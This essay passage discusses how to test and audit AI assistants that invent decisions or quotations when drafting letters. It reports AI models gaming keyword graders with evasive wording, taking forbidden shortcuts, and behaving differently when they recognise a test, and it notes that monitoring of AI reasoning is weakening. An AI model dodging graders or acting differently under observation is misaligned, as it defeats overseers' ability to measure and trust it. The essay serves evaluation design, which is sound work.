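Researchers already test models on related skills, such as attributing quotations. In *Fast and Accurate Quotation Attribution in Literary Texts*, Michel, Attali and Epure (2026) report 94.5 per cent accuracy in matching quotations to their speakers, on a collection of more than 35,000 quotations from 22 English novels. A similar tool could check whether a letter credits the whole council with one councillor's remark about the hospital. However, a quotation in a drafted letter may have no speaker at all, unlike those in a novel.

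The closest research to the problem of invented quotations is on invented citations. *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) reviews a study in which error rates fell from over 70 per cent with GPT-3 to under 50 per cent with GPT-4. It also describes ALCE, a benchmark on which the best systems fully supported only about half of their answers with citations. Both results come from much older models. A citation is also easier to check than a claim such as "one member told us she can't afford her heating", because a reader can look it up.

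Work on clarifying questions is more recent. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) sorts research agents' responses to vague requests into three types: the agent asked a question, stated an assumption and carried on, or showed no sign of noticing the vagueness. A letter with two alternative wordings is roughly the second type, and the original strike letter is the third. Recording the type would help a developer see why a model's U was high and choose how to train it, because a model that misses the gap needs different training from one that detects it and guesses.

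Most of these tests look at a single response, but many drafts are written over long conversations. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests models for undesirable behaviour towards users. Across 15 models, it found a rank correlation of 0.73 between violation rates in opening replies and in longer conversations. One-reply tests therefore give a fair idea of which models will do better in a long exchange, but a model that starts well could still add the angry members on the fourth revision.

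### When wording is enough to pass

The paired test will soon become less useful if a developer uses it for training as well as measurement. If the grader mostly looks for words such as "decided" and "agreed", the model can learn to write "After careful consideration, the committee finds the offer too low", which avoids both words but makes much the same claim. It could also add "according to the information provided" to sentences that no information supports.

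Model graders are vulnerable to this because they can follow a rule's wording too closely. OpenAI's specification limited models to generic advice and a disclaimer in emergencies. Ahmed and colleagues found that graders therefore marked down responses that explained how to do CPR.

Kutasov and colleagues found a related problem when they trained a model on dilemmas very similar to the test. The model improved on the test but not on separate measures of misconduct, so the training made misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A developer should therefore keep the paired requests out of training and train on different kinds of text, such as speeches or meeting reports.

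Some of the requests could come from real failures, such as the reversed summary of residents' comments in Everett. OpenAI has found that improving long-running agents' performance on tests based on real incidents led to safer behaviour in use.

### When the model recognises the test

Models can often tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it studied distinguished the two internally. It also mentions an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment of a model because the model so often said it was being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's reviewers linked this awareness to a concrete choice in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.2. Cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether those choices made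 the model look better or worse.

Being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In quick and tentative experiments, peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, added a line to a task saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took a forbidden shortcut in 7 per cent of attempts instead of 34, while its predecessor's behaviour barely changed. But Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that six models did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose improved its results, and telling it a wrong purpose worsened them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which models that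 said they were being tested behaved much as usual.

In the paired test, the danger is probably that a model will misjudge the purpose of the request. It might treat a short request from an unnamed branch as a test of writing style and add vivid details, or as a test of honesty and use brackets. Reading the model's reasoning could reveal such guesses, but this may become less reliable, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

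A model would be less likely to recognise a test built from real requests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that takes past conversations, removes the old model's reply and has a new model write another. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of these replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real ones and nearly all of the conventional tests. A developer could find past chats in which someone pasted in meeting minutes and asked for a letter, then replay each one with and without the minutes. The pairs would be almost entirely real, although some requests would need light editing to remove mentions of the missing minutes.

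Outsiders have less data to test with, because companies rarely share private chats. OpenAI also tried its method on WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Its estimates of how often models misbehave were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Outsiders could still use such estimates to distinguish a model that invents mandates in 2 per cent of letters from one that does so in 30 per cent.

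### What the assistant can't see

The paired test doesn't measure how well an assistant handles people who lie to it, because a model that reports a decision from forged minutes is behaving correctly by the test's standard. The tester can check only whether the model claims more than the forged minutes support.

Assistants that remember past conversations add a further risk, because they may record a casual remark as fact. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) tested memory tools with five phrasings of a claim that someone called Alice had become an administrator, including one in the middle of chatter about a broken coffee machine. Two of the tools turned all five into a confident, dated record of her new status. Likewise, if a branch secretary once mentioned that "the chair's happy for me to deal with pay", the assistant's notes could record a permanent mandate. Some test requests should therefore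 come weeks after such a remark, to check that the assistant still leaves the committee's decision open.

The assistant also rarely learns what happened to its draft. The secretary may fill in the blanks correctly, guess, or delete the brackets and keep the more impressive wording, so an assistant with a U of zero could still contribute to many false letters.

### Comparing the chats with the letters

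To find out, an auditor would have to compare chat records with what groups actually issued, as reporters have done with cities in Washington State and Georgia. A union that provides an assistant to its branches could do this more systematically:

1. Choose issued letters at random, so that abandoned drafts don't count.
2. List each letter's claims of mandate and check them against the minutes.
3. For every claim without support, search the chat to see whether the assistant or the secretary introduced it.
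4. Check what became of each blank.

Suppose the auditor reads 100 letters and finds 12 with an unsupported claim. If the assistant invented the claim in nine of them, the developer has a training problem. If the assistant left a blank in nine of them and the secretary filled it in falsely, training the assistant further would help very little. The union would do better to require the chair's approval before a letter goes out.

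Chats about a pay dispute may contain members' names, health problems and the lowest offer the committee would accept. An employer would want to read them, so the union should let only a few trusted people see them and delete them on a fixed date. A tribe might refuse any outside audit, and under the CARE principle of authority to control, that would be its decision. Groups that volunteer for audits are also likely to be the ones that keep careful records, so their results would make assistants look better than they are.

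A branch can do a simpler version without chat records. Two members who didn't write the letters could take the ten most recent ones to the annual meeting and look in the minutes for the decision behind each "we".
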